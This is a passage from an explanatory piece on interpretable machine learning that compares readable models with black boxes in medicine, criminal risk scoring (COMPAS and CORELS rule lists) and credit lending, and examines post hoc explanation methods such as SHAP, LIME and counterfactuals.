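The argument is right about where the problem came from, but it doesn't remove the need for readable models, because someone has to notice that the data don't fit the decision. The researchers could have noticed before training, by asking what care the patients had received. By Caruana's account, the rule prompted them to ask. A clinical trial of the network might also have exposed the problem, but only after some asthmatic patients had become sicker at home.

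### Finding faults in the data of New York's power grid

The heart-rate discovery resembles Rudin's experience predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. Her team worked with written notes from repair calls, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. Even the well-organised parts of this data were hard to combine into one database.

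The team interpreted the results and found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, which they could correct before refitting the model. According to Rudin, the most accurate models from this process had few terms, each with a clear meaning.

Her account is credible but hard to weigh, because she offers no comparison with a team that did the same job with black boxes. Once someone has used a readable model to find a fault and has repaired the data, a black box can also benefit from the repair. The example therefore supports using readable models during development more strongly than it supports deploying them. In the pneumonia project, too, the rule learner was useful even though the team did not choose it for patients.

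### Whether the gap stays small on other tables

Two hospital datasets and a power grid are too few to show what usually happens. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of readable methods, tested nine methods for predicting a quantity and seven for yes-or-no questions, with four methods on both lists, on 216 tables of real data. It did not include a black box, so its results can rank readable methods against each other but cannot show what people give up by using them instead of a black box.

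On the 137 tables where the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear regression ranked near the bottom, so a study that compares black boxes only with linear regression can overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. On the 79 yes-or-no tables, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

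Billa and colleagues also tested the methods under an artificial distribution shift, for example by removing a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and testing on that quarter. EBMs and symbolic regression were still among the best performers. The comparison included no black box, so it does not show whether readable models handle unfamiliar cases better than opaque ones.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares EBMs with black boxes on 40 datasets. The EBMs had an average AUC of 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two widely used programs that build boosted trees. However, 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBMs had a clearer lead on those. The published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real datasets. Differences this small would rarely matter in practice,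 so the EBMs' overall first place should not count for much, but the results are good evidence that EBMs can match boosted trees on many ordinary tables.

An average can hide large gaps on individual datasets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a study of nearly 100 classification datasets, in which a more explainable white-box model could replace a black box without losing accuracy on almost 70%. On the remaining 30% or so, the switch reduced accuracy, though the article does not say by how much.

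The table gives F1 scores for four of the seven datasets in *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025). F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. XNNTab is the paper's own partly readable network.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income level, from census data | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
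| Type of forest, from map data | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

On income and credit, the best fully readable method was within 0.03 of XGBoost. On the other two tasks it was 0.10 and 0.19 behind. The forest result counts against the view that meaningful columns are enough to close the gap, since map data include columns such as altitude and slope. Even the decision tree's 0.844 may overstate how well readable methods perform, because Elhadri and colleagues allowed trees up to 20 levels deep. Billa and colleagues stopped at six because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points. But Elhadri and colleagues did not test an additive model, which might have done better than either of the readable methods they chose.

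### Partly readable networks for tables

The black boxes have also improved. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of past cases and an unlabelled new case, it returns a prediction without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that one recent example, TabPFN-2.5, matches complicated combinations of models that take four hours to tune. Comparing EBMs with XGBoost alone may therefore leave out the strongest black-box competitor.

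Miftachov and colleagues tried to make one of these networks, TabICL, easier to inspect. They kept most of the network but replaced its last stage with a weighted average of past patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients who resemble the new one. If the patients who died have a combined weight of 0.8, the predicted risk of death is 80%. A doctor can see how much each past patient counted. On 55 datasets, three versions of this method averaged between 82.8% and 82.9% accuracy, compared with 83.05% for a single run of TabICL and 83.33% for its usual form, which averages many runs.

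The averaging is easy to follow, but the network still determines which past patients count as similar, and nobody can tell how. Reassuringly, Miftachov and colleagues found that on a diabetes dataset, the cases their method treated as similar were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. But this checks the network's behaviour after the fact and doesn't show how it compares patients in general.

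The list of past cases can also be too long to use. With the most accurate settings, the weights were spread, on average, over the equivalent of 12% to 29% of the training cases. For a hospital with 1,000 past patients, that would be roughly 120 to 290 people behind each prediction. The loss in accuracy was about 0.2 percentage points with these long lists. A version that used only the five most similar cases was easy to inspect, but its loss was nearly 1.8 points, which left its accuracy at 81.3%.

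Such a list might not have exposed the asthma problem. It could show a doctor that an asthmatic patient's nearest matches had mostly survived, but not whether the network had matched them because of asthma. If the records left out intensive care, the list would also not show that the matched patients had received it.

XNNTab has a similar opaque part, the layers that compute its features. Elhadri and colleagues train an ordinary neural network, then use a second one, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert its last internal layer into features, only some of which are active for any given case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To say what a feature means, they look for a simple rule that fits the cases that activate it most. One feature in the census data gets the rule "not married, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education", which covers 61% of those cases.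 Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but concede that the rules are post hoc and that some features have none. In the forest task, an average prediction involves 115 active features.

*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) presents NAMformer, another network for tabular data, which is about as accurate as its opaque counterpart and gives a readable curve for the separate effect of each input. The curves do not explain how the network combines several inputs, so they would not show how the effect of cancer varies with age.

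GAMformer, which Miftachov and colleagues mention as earlier work, is a foundation model that takes a table of data and produces the curves of an additive model. People cannot follow how the network arrives at the curves, but the finished model makes predictions by adding them up, so a doctor could read it and correct the asthma term, just as in the 2015 model.

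## Predicting rearrest in Broward County

The opaque model in Broward County, Florida, was COMPAS, a commercial product that courts were already using, whereas researchers in the pneumonia project had compared models they built themselves. Outsiders could compare COMPAS's predictions with what happened to thousands of defendants. A list of three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

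### What COMPAS does

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns COMPAS. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest. Some have little to do with the defendant's own actions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison or how many friends take illegal drugs. The program converts the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), courts had used COMPAS to assess over a million people since 1998.

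In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published a dataset that made it possible to test the scores. It covers 7,214 people in Broward County who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014, and shows whether they faced a new charge within two years. 48% did. Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would therefore be right 52% of the time, so a useful method has to do better.

### The three rules

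Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran CORELS, the rule-list program described earlier, on the 6,907 people with complete records. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth of the data for testing each time. Seven of the ten runs produced this list, apart from differences in the order of the rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
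2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no rearrest.

The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

Anyone can apply the list without a computer. It predicts that a 30-year-old with two prior offences will not be rearrested, but that one with four will be. A judge can also see predictions that might be objectionable, such as the one that a 19-year-old man with no record will be rearrested.

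People influenced the list before CORELS ran. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age groups with five, which divided the under-25s more finely. They turned the records into 13 yes-or-no features, and a separate step formed about 122 conditions from these, singly or in pairs, that a rule could use. CORELS then selected which conditions to include and in what order.

### Proving that a list is optimal

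CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

*R* = *ℓ* + *λK*

where *ℓ* is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules (not counting the final "in all other cases"), and *λ* is a penalty that the researchers choose. With *λ* = 0.01, each extra rule costs as much as getting another 1% of people wrong.

The following example uses counts from *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, which uses the same ProPublica data. An empty list that predicts "no rearrest" for everyone is wrong about the 3,471 people who were rearrested, so *R* = 3,471/7,214 = 0.481. Adding a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 18 to 20 changes the prediction for 220 people. It corrects the prediction for the 173 who were rearrested and makes it wrong for the other 47, so errors fall by 126, to 3,345. The error rate is now 0.464, and adding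 the penalty of 0.01 gives *R* = 0.474, which is lower than 0.481, so the rule is worth including. With *λ* = 0.02, *R* would be 0.484 and the empty list would be better.

Checking every possible list would take too long, because 122 conditions give about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound, which builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. The first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's errors. The *R* of any list with a given beginning is therefore at least the errors made so far plus the penalty for the rules so far.

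Suppose the best complete list found so far has *R* = 0.37, and the program is testing a beginning of four rules that already gets 34% of people wrong. No list that starts this way can score below 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the program discards all of them without examining each one. Other theorems let it discard more. For example, a rule that applies to fewer than 1% of people can't correct enough errors to offset its penalty of 0.01. When no beginnings are left, the program has either scored or ruled out every possible list, so the best one it has found is optimal. Rudin reports that this took under a minute on the Broward County data.

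Most methods for building decision trees add one condition at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that step, and don't measure how much better another tree might have been. If the resulting tree performs badly, the researcher can't tell whether readable models are unsuited to the task or the search missed a good one. The proof from CORELS removes this uncertainty, but only for rule lists made from the supplied conditions, on the training data, at the chosen *λ*. It doesn't show that the list is the best readable model of any kind, or that it will predict well for new people.

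### How accurate the predictions were

Averaged over the ten test sets of new people, the CORELS lists (with *λ* = 0.005) were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. Each test set had about 692 people, and in a group that size, chance alone typically shifts measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. The half-point difference is therefore too small to show that either is more accurate.

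COMPAS is a black box that was not produced by machine learning, so matching its accuracy can't show that a black box trained on these records would do no better. But Angelino and colleagues also report that their rule lists were as accurate as random forests, which are opaque and learn from data.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with members of the public. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each read short descriptions of 50 defendants. Each description gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and then learned the right answer. Twenty people judged each of 1,000 defendants, and their majority vote was the group's prediction.

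| Predictor | Test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule list | Ten test sets, about 692 people each | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | The same ten test sets | 66.0% |
| Majority vote of 20 lay people | Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants | 67% |
| COMPAS | The same 1,000 defendants | 65.2% |
| Average lay person alone | 50 of the 1,000 defendants each | 62% |

Dressel and Farid also fitted a simple linear model with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, and found it "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs. They concluded that their results cast doubt on algorithmic prediction of reoffending in general. Equivant called the study "highly misleading", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*.

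Later work gives stronger evidence that simple models can match complex ones than that people can match models. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results on the original task, with 64% accuracy for lay people and 65% for COMPAS. A logistic regression using the same facts the participants saw reached 68%. But when the researchers asked about rearrest for *violent* crime, which happened to only 11% of defendants, lay people were right 83% of the time if they learned the answer after each case and 60% if they didn't, compared with 89% for both COMPAS and the regression. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback. The models' 89% was no better than predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime.

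Lin and colleagues also studied another risk checklist, the LSI-R, in a state where 9% of people returned to prison, and gave participants 15 facts about each person instead of five. When participants ranked people by risk, the riskier half contained 58% of those who returned to prison. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for logistic regression. More information can therefore improve predictions, and two inputs will not always be enough, but logistic regression, which did best here, is a weighted sum that people can read.

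A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether predicted risks match actual rates of reoffending, which matters to a judge choosing between release, supervision and jail. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, used as a probability the share of the 20 lay people who predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and compared it with how often defendants did reoffend. The crowd was overconfident. Logistic regression came much closer to the true rates, and boosted trees, a black box, were slightly better than that. This small gain is the clearest advantage for an opaque method in the Broward County data.

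The CORELS list predicts only yes or no, but another readable form, the scoring system, gives probabilities. In one that Rudin describes, a person gets a point for each of several facts, such as having at least two prior arrests or being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. Totals run from −1 to 4. The system converts a total of 0 into a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 into 50% and 2 into 73.1%. A learning program called RiskSLIM chose the facts and the points, although the result looks like something a probation officer might have drawn up.

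### What secrecy adds

If a short public list of rules is as accurate as COMPAS, the courts gain no accuracy on this task from the program's opacity. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because it is complex. Rudin's explanation is that a company can charge for a secret formula but has no obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't settle even simple questions about the program. After Dressel and Farid's study appeared, Equivant replied that only six inputs feed the risk score and that the rest are "needs factors" that don't affect it, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. This may be true, but a defendant can't check it.

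The number of inputs that count affects how often mistakes get into the score. Rudin argues that long forms make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 130 are right is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. If Equivant is correct that only six inputs count, the chance of an error in one of those six is about 6%. For the three facts in the CORELS list, it is about 3%. The 1% rate is an assumption, and many errors would not change the score much, so these figures don't measure how many defendants get the wrong score. Publishing a formula doesn't prevent mistakes, but it lets a defence lawyer redo the calculation and find them. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a fully public score with nine factors,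 in serious criminal cases.

Judges can also misunderstand what a score covers when its formula is secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so the judge has to combine that with the score. She suspects many judges don't know this. With the rule list, they would see that the current charge is missing.

Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS score, argued that using a formula he couldn't examine violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that the court reasoned his sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but urged caution in using the program. Judges could continue to use the score, but reports that included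 it had to warn them about its limitations, including the secrecy of the formula.

### Why different models tie

Rule lists, weighted sums, random forests, COMPAS and groups of strangers all score between about 64% and 68% on the main Broward County task. Very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

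The Rashomon set makes this idea precise. If *L*(*f*) is the error rate of a model *f*, and *f*\* is the best model of the kind being considered, the set contains every *f* for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ*

where *θ* is a small tolerance. If the best rule list is wrong 33% of the time and *θ* is 0.01, every list with an error rate of up to 34% belongs to the set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) also uses the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of all models of that kind that are in the set. If 2,000 lists out of a million qualify, the ratio is 0.2%.

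Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), connected the size of this set to the existence of simple models. Every possible model can be pictured as a point on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. Simple models may be scattered widely enough that every circle of a certain size contains at least one. If so, a Rashomon set with room for four such circles that don't overlap must contain at least four simple models, all nearly as accurate as the best model. A large set therefore gives researchers a reason to look for a simple, accurate model before anyone has found one.

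Later work suggests that the set is large because of noise, meaning variation in the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. Whether police arrest someone in the next two years depends on things that records from the time of the first arrest don't contain, such as a new job or a chance encounter with a patrol car. Two people with identical records can have different outcomes, and any model will be wrong about one of them.

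Noise brings models' error rates closer together. Suppose two models would be wrong 10% and 14% of the time if chance played no part, and chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes. The first model is now wrong in 70% of the cases it got wrong before (7% of the total) and 30% of the cases it got right (27%), so its error rate is 34%. The second model's is 35.6%. The gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1.6, so with a tolerance of 2 points both models now belong to the Rashomon set. The gap is also harder to measure, because on a test set of 692 people, sampling error would typically shift the first model's measured error rate by 1.1 points before the noise and 1.8 points after it.

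In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains that noise makes measured error more variable. An analyst who wants a model that also works on new cases must then choose from a simpler family of models, because a complicated one would fit the noise. In the simpler family, a larger fraction of the models looks about equally good. Breiman believed both that many good models usually exist and that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin argues that these beliefs can't both hold for the same problem if there is enough noise and the simpler models can approximate the complicated ones well.

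### What the theory leaves open

Both conditions can fail. People agree almost perfectly about whether a clear photograph shows a cat or a dog, so there is little noise to obscure the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. Rule lists about individual pixels are also very different from anything an accurate image network computes. The theory gives no reason to expect a short list to do well here.

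Noise is not enough without the second condition. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an even number of ten independent yes-or-no facts are true, each fact is equally likely to be true or false, and chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. The best model would be right 70% of the time. A list of three rules with two conditions each can use at most six of the facts, and it would do no better than a coin toss, because the remaining facts decide whether the total is even. A researcher who allowed only such rule lists would never find the pattern, even though it is easy to put into words, and might conclude that the task needed a black box.

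"Simple" in this theory also has a mathematical meaning, such as a formula with fewer terms, and a simpler model may still be too long for anyone to follow. Researchers can also prove that a good simple model exists without knowing how to find it. CORELS can search about 122 conditions in under a minute, but Angelino and colleagues describe it as suited to large rather than massive problems.

The theory can therefore explain the Broward County result, but it doesn't guarantee similar results elsewhere. It also fits the additive models' success on the pneumonia data, where outcomes were hard to predict too. How much of an outcome counts as noise depends on the inputs. If courts began to record something that strongly predicted rearrest, part of what now counts as chance would become predictable, and simple and complex models could start to differ in performance.

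### Equal accuracy, different defendants

Models in the same Rashomon set can disagree about individuals. Dartmouth College reports that COMPAS made the same prediction as Dressel and Farid's participants for 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. COMPAS was 65.2% accurate and the participants were 67% accurate, so both must have been right about roughly 507 people and both wrong about roughly 185. For the other 308, one predicted rearrest and the other did not. A defendant's treatment could depend on which of two similarly accurate methods the county chose.

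Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that a large Rashomon set may include models that meet other requirements, such as fairness or reliance on inputs that people trust. In Broward County, a court could avoid questions about a defendant's parents or friends without losing accuracy. But it would still have to justify its choice of model to the people whom another equally accurate model would have classed as low risk. With a readable model, it could at least tell them which facts determined their classification.

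### Biased arrest records

All these methods predict arrests or charges, not crime itself. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the data will contain that difference, and even a readable model can learn it.

The CORELS list does not use race, and none of the optimal lists did even when Angelino and colleagues included race as an input. Yet the list's errors differ by race in nearly the same way as those of COMPAS. Among people who were not rearrested, both methods wrongly predicted rearrest more often for black defendants than for white ones, and among people who were rearrested, both failed to predict it more often for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history could explain this, because black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 prior crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

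Those records may reflect policing. IEEE Spectrum quotes Farid as saying that police arrest black people for drug offences at nearly four times the rate for white people, and that racial bias in the justice system may account for part of the difference in rearrest rates. Suppose two 30-year-old men carry illegal drugs equally often, but police search people in the first man's neighbourhood twice as often, so he has four prior offences on record and the second man has two. The third rule predicts rearrest for the first man only. If the police keep patrolling in the same way, they will also catch him more often in future, so the prediction will often come true. Testing the model on later arrests would therefore give it a better score for the bias, much as testing the pneumonia model on past patients gave it a better score for the asthma pattern.

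Anyone reading the list can see that it uses prior offences and can ask how the county came to record them. Angelino and colleagues say this makes fairness easier to debate, though they concede that their own models may not be fair. But correcting the bias is harder than correcting the asthma term, because a doctor could say roughly how dangerous asthma is, while nobody has a reliable count of undetected crimes. If the limit were raised from three prior offences to five, the list would wrongly label fewer black defendants, but it would also miss more people who go on to be rearrested, and the data can't show which of those arrests reflect heavier policing.

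Replacing the model with a judge's own estimate would not avoid the problem. The legal scholar Mayson argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that any prediction based on an unequal past carries the inequality forward, whether a person or a program makes it. She wants the law to define more clearly which risks matter, and argues that a risk cannot justify state coercion if it can't be measured without racial distortion. On that view, some predictions should not be used against defendants even if the model is accurate and everyone can read it.

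## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

In Eric Loomis's case, the sentencing judge could consult a score whose formula Loomis could not examine. Lenders have less freedom, because rejected applicants in the US and the EU have a legal right to reasons. A lender can try to meet this duty while keeping an opaque model by using a second method to produce the reasons. Whether that is a good compromise depends on how much accuracy the opaque model adds and whether the reasons are true.

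### The FICO challenge

The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) produces the predominant consumer credit score in the US. In 2018 it released data on past borrowers and ran a competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Accounts differ on what FICO asked for. Rudin, whose team entered, writes that the instructions were to create a black box and explain it afterwards. When FICO announced the winners, it described a call for models with "both high accuracy and explainability". *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the paper by Rudin's team, reports that the guidelines asked for reasons for individual predictions and for general information such as which inputs mattered most. The guidelines did not necessarily require a model that people could read in full.

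The data cover about 10,000 homeowners who applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each application has 23 columns from credit bureau records, such as the average age of the person's accounts and the share of accounts never paid late. The task was to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years of opening the account. About half did, so these were not typical borrowers. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) infer that FICO's sample consisted of people whose risk was especially hard to judge.

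Rudin's team, most of them at Duke University, expected a readable model to do as well as a black box on columns with such clear meanings. They sorted the 23 columns into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and built an additive model with two stages. In the first stage, the model adds up points for the applicant's values within each group and converts each total into a probability of default based on that group alone. In the second, it multiplies each of the ten probabilities by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a final probability. Banks have long built credit scores by hand in a similar way, but here a program learns the points and weights from data.

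One group contains a single column, the "external risk estimate", where a higher number means a safer borrower.

| External risk estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The program learned these points as a series of thresholds. An applicant gets 0.768 points for being below 81, another 0.595 for below 76, 0.748 for below 71 and 0.782 for below 64. Everyone with a recorded value also loses 1.094 points. Someone with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and so gets 1.799 points. The fitting procedure does not allow negative points for a threshold, so a better estimate cannot raise the predicted risk. FICO had asked entrants to respect such one-way relationships for several columns. These restrictions add hand-written knowledge to a model learned from data, and they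 rule out absurd results such as penalising someone for a longer credit history.

The external risk estimate also limits the model's transparency, because a reader can see exactly how much weight the model gives it but not how it was calculated. Chen and colleagues describe it as a consolidated version of other risk markers.

The team tested their model on ten parts of the data, holding back each part in turn. They ran the rival methods twice, once on the original columns and once on the yes-or-no columns prepared for their own model, such as "is the estimate below 64?"

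| Method | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-stage model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression, prepared columns | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, prepared columns | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network, prepared columns | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original columns | No | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression, original columns | Yes | 69.9% | 0.771 |
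| Two-layer neural network, original columns | No | 68.4% | 0.750 |

Accuracy on the prepared columns typically varied by about two percentage points from one test set to the next, so the order of the top four methods means little. Preparing the columns affected accuracy much more than switching from a readable method to an opaque one. The opaque methods' poor results on the original columns are a little suspicious, because boosted trees can find useful thresholds without this preparation. Better tuning might have improved those results. But even on the prepared columns, no opaque method did better than the Duke model.

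An even simpler model, from IBM, won the competition. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on IBM's software for explaining models, reports that the entry consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time, compared with around 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO's judges gave data scientists the explanations, asked them to work out what the model had predicted, and also took account of how long they needed. A model with six conditions has an obvious advantage in such a test. The Duke team received a separate recognition award.

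### Three ways to explain a refusal

Many lenders use models that nobody can summarise in six conditions. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows what the main post hoc methods do with such a model. Suppose a black box predicts default from two facts, whether the applicant recently missed a payment and whether they have a high card balance. Its predicted risks are:

| | Low balance | High balance |
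|---|---|---|
| **No missed payment** | 10% | 20% |
| **Missed payment** | 30% | 60% |

A quarter of applicants fall into each cell, so the average risk is 30%. The bank lends to anyone with a risk of up to 35%. It refuses an applicant who has missed a payment and has a high balance, because her risk is 60%.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, explains why her risk is 30 points above average. It starts from the average prediction and reveals her facts one at a time. Among people who have missed a payment, the average risk is 45%, so learning about the missed payment first adds 15 points, and learning about the balance adds the other 15. Among people with a high balance, the average is 40%. In this order the balance adds 10 points and the missed payment adds 20. SHAP averages over all possible orders:

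| Order | Missed payment | High balance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | +15 | +15 |
| High balance first | +20 | +10 |
| SHAP value | +17.5 | +12.5 |

The two values add up to 30 points. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, this is the only way of sharing the credit that always adds up to the prediction and meets two other reasonable conditions. With 23 columns there are over eight million combinations of known and unknown facts, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also often treats the columns as independent, so it tests the model on applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a recent late payment and a perfect payment record.

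LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is the method described earlier that fits a weighted sum to the black box's answers for altered copies of a case. Copies that closely resemble the applicant count for more. In this example there are only four possible people. If the applicant herself gets a weight of 1, copies with one fact changed get 0.5 and the copy with both changed gets 0.25, the best-fitting sum is about

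risk = 1.1 + 33.3 (if missed payment) + 23.3 (if high balance)

This puts her risk at just under 58%, not 60%. A simple sum cannot show that the missed payment and the high balance together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the black box behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user. With more inputs, LIME also has to choose its altered copies at random, so a second run can produce different reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty that sampling introduces.

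A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The lender looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, or offers several alternatives. In an invented example, an applicant would have got the loan with either a low balance, which would have reduced her risk to 30%, or no missed payment, which would have reduced it to 20%.

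The applicant would draw different conclusions from these three explanations. SHAP and LIME both rank the missed payment first. She cannot undo that, but she can pay down her balance. SHAP attributes 12.5 points of her risk to the balance, yet paying it down would cut her risk by 30 points. Both numbers are correct, because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with herself at a lower balance. She would therefore be wrong to read "+12.5" as the benefit of paying off her card.

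### Whether the reasons are true

Rudin's main objection to explaining a black box is that the explanation can't be completely faithful to it. If an explanation computed exactly what the black box computes for every applicant, the lender could make its decisions with the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, then 1,000 out of 10,000 applicants would receive an explanation that points to the opposite decision from the one the lender made. Rudin concludes that if people can't trust the explanations, they can't trust the black box either. Lundberg and Lee accept part of her premise, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

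The 90% figure is illustrative, and a lender could find those 1,000 applicants by comparing the two outputs. The other 9,000 may be a bigger problem, because an explanation can reproduce a decision while giving reasons the model never used. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, in which journalists fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of depending on race. But as with the CORELS list, age and criminal history could have produced the pattern without any use of race. Similarly, an explanation might attribute a refusal to an applicant's number of accounts when the model had used their age.

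Reasons can also be true but incomplete. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that refuses someone for having "too many accounts open" while accepting another person with the same number. Both decisions could follow from the same model if the number of accounts matters only in combination with something else. They also describe how a credit agency might praise a customer for using little credit while warning that having fewer than five accounts makes them look riskier, so the customer can't tell whether to open another account.

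Rudin's argument works best against explanations that claim to describe the whole model. A counterfactual makes a much narrower claim. If the lender has run the black box on the altered application, the statement "you would have been accepted with a low balance" is true, although nobody could use it to decide other people's applications. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change differs from person to person and depends on circumstances outside the lender's data. Paying off $1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. Wachter and colleagues propose offering several counterfactuals, partly for this reason, and considering which facts a person can change.

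The Duke team also developed a post hoc explanation that avoids some of these problems. For one applicant, their program reports that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data with an external risk estimate below 63 and a card balance above 73% of their limit. The program searches for rules with no exceptions among past cases, and it would work equally well on a black box. Chen and colleagues call the result a summary because it doesn't reveal how the model calculated the risk. A future applicant could still be an exception, but no past applicant could complain that the lender had applied the rule to them and not to someone else who met its conditions.

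An imperfect explanation can still reveal a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on test data. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. Developers can check such clues against the data, so it hardly matters if some of the others LIME gives are false. An applicant refused credit doesn't have the data and usually has to take the lender's reasons on trust.

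### Turning explanations back into predictors

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) offers a way to measure how much post hoc explanations leave out. Selbæk and Hammer reason that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They computed SHAP values for many training cases and averaged them into one curve for each input. To predict a new case, they read a number off each curve and added the numbers up. They did the same with LIME, and tested both on 13 real datasets with four types of black box.

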